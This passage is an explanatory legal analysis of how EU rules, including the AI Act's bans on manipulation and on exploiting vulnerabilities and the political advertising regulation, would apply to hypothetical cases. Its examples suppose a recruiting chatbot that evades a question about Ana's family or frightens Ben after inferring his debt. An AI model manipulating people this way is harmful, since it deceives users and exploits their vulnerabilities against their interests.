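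The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans aren't binding, but they indicate how it interprets the article. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions if it is transparent and respects people's ability to choose freely. So a recruiting chatbot that identified itself and honestly answered questions about Ana's family would have a better defence than one that changed the subject.

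Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require the influence to be hidden. But its list of vulnerabilities is much narrower than Susser and colleagues' idea of vulnerability, and doesn't include a liking for recognition or a tendency to worry. If the chatbot frightened Ben because it had worked out that he was deeply in debt, his economic situation might qualify, though somebody would still have to show the harm.

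The EU also has rules on political advertising, in Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025. They don't cover job offers, but they would apply if a campaign sent Ana an online advertisement that appealed to pride and Ben one that appealed to fear. The campaign could use personal data to target them only if it had collected the data from them and they had explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It could not profile them using especially sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or health.

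These rules restrict the information used to choose an appeal, not the emotion it evokes. They would rule out personality scores inferred from data about people's Facebook friends, like those in the Cambridge Analytica case. They might allow scores from a questionnaire that a voter filled in for the campaign and agreed to let it use, unless the scores revealed something sensitive. The ban on profiling by political opinion could limit persuasion more, because Tappin and colleagues found that targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could work as well as targeting by several. A campaign could still frighten every voter with the same one-sided advertisement, since that requires no personal data.
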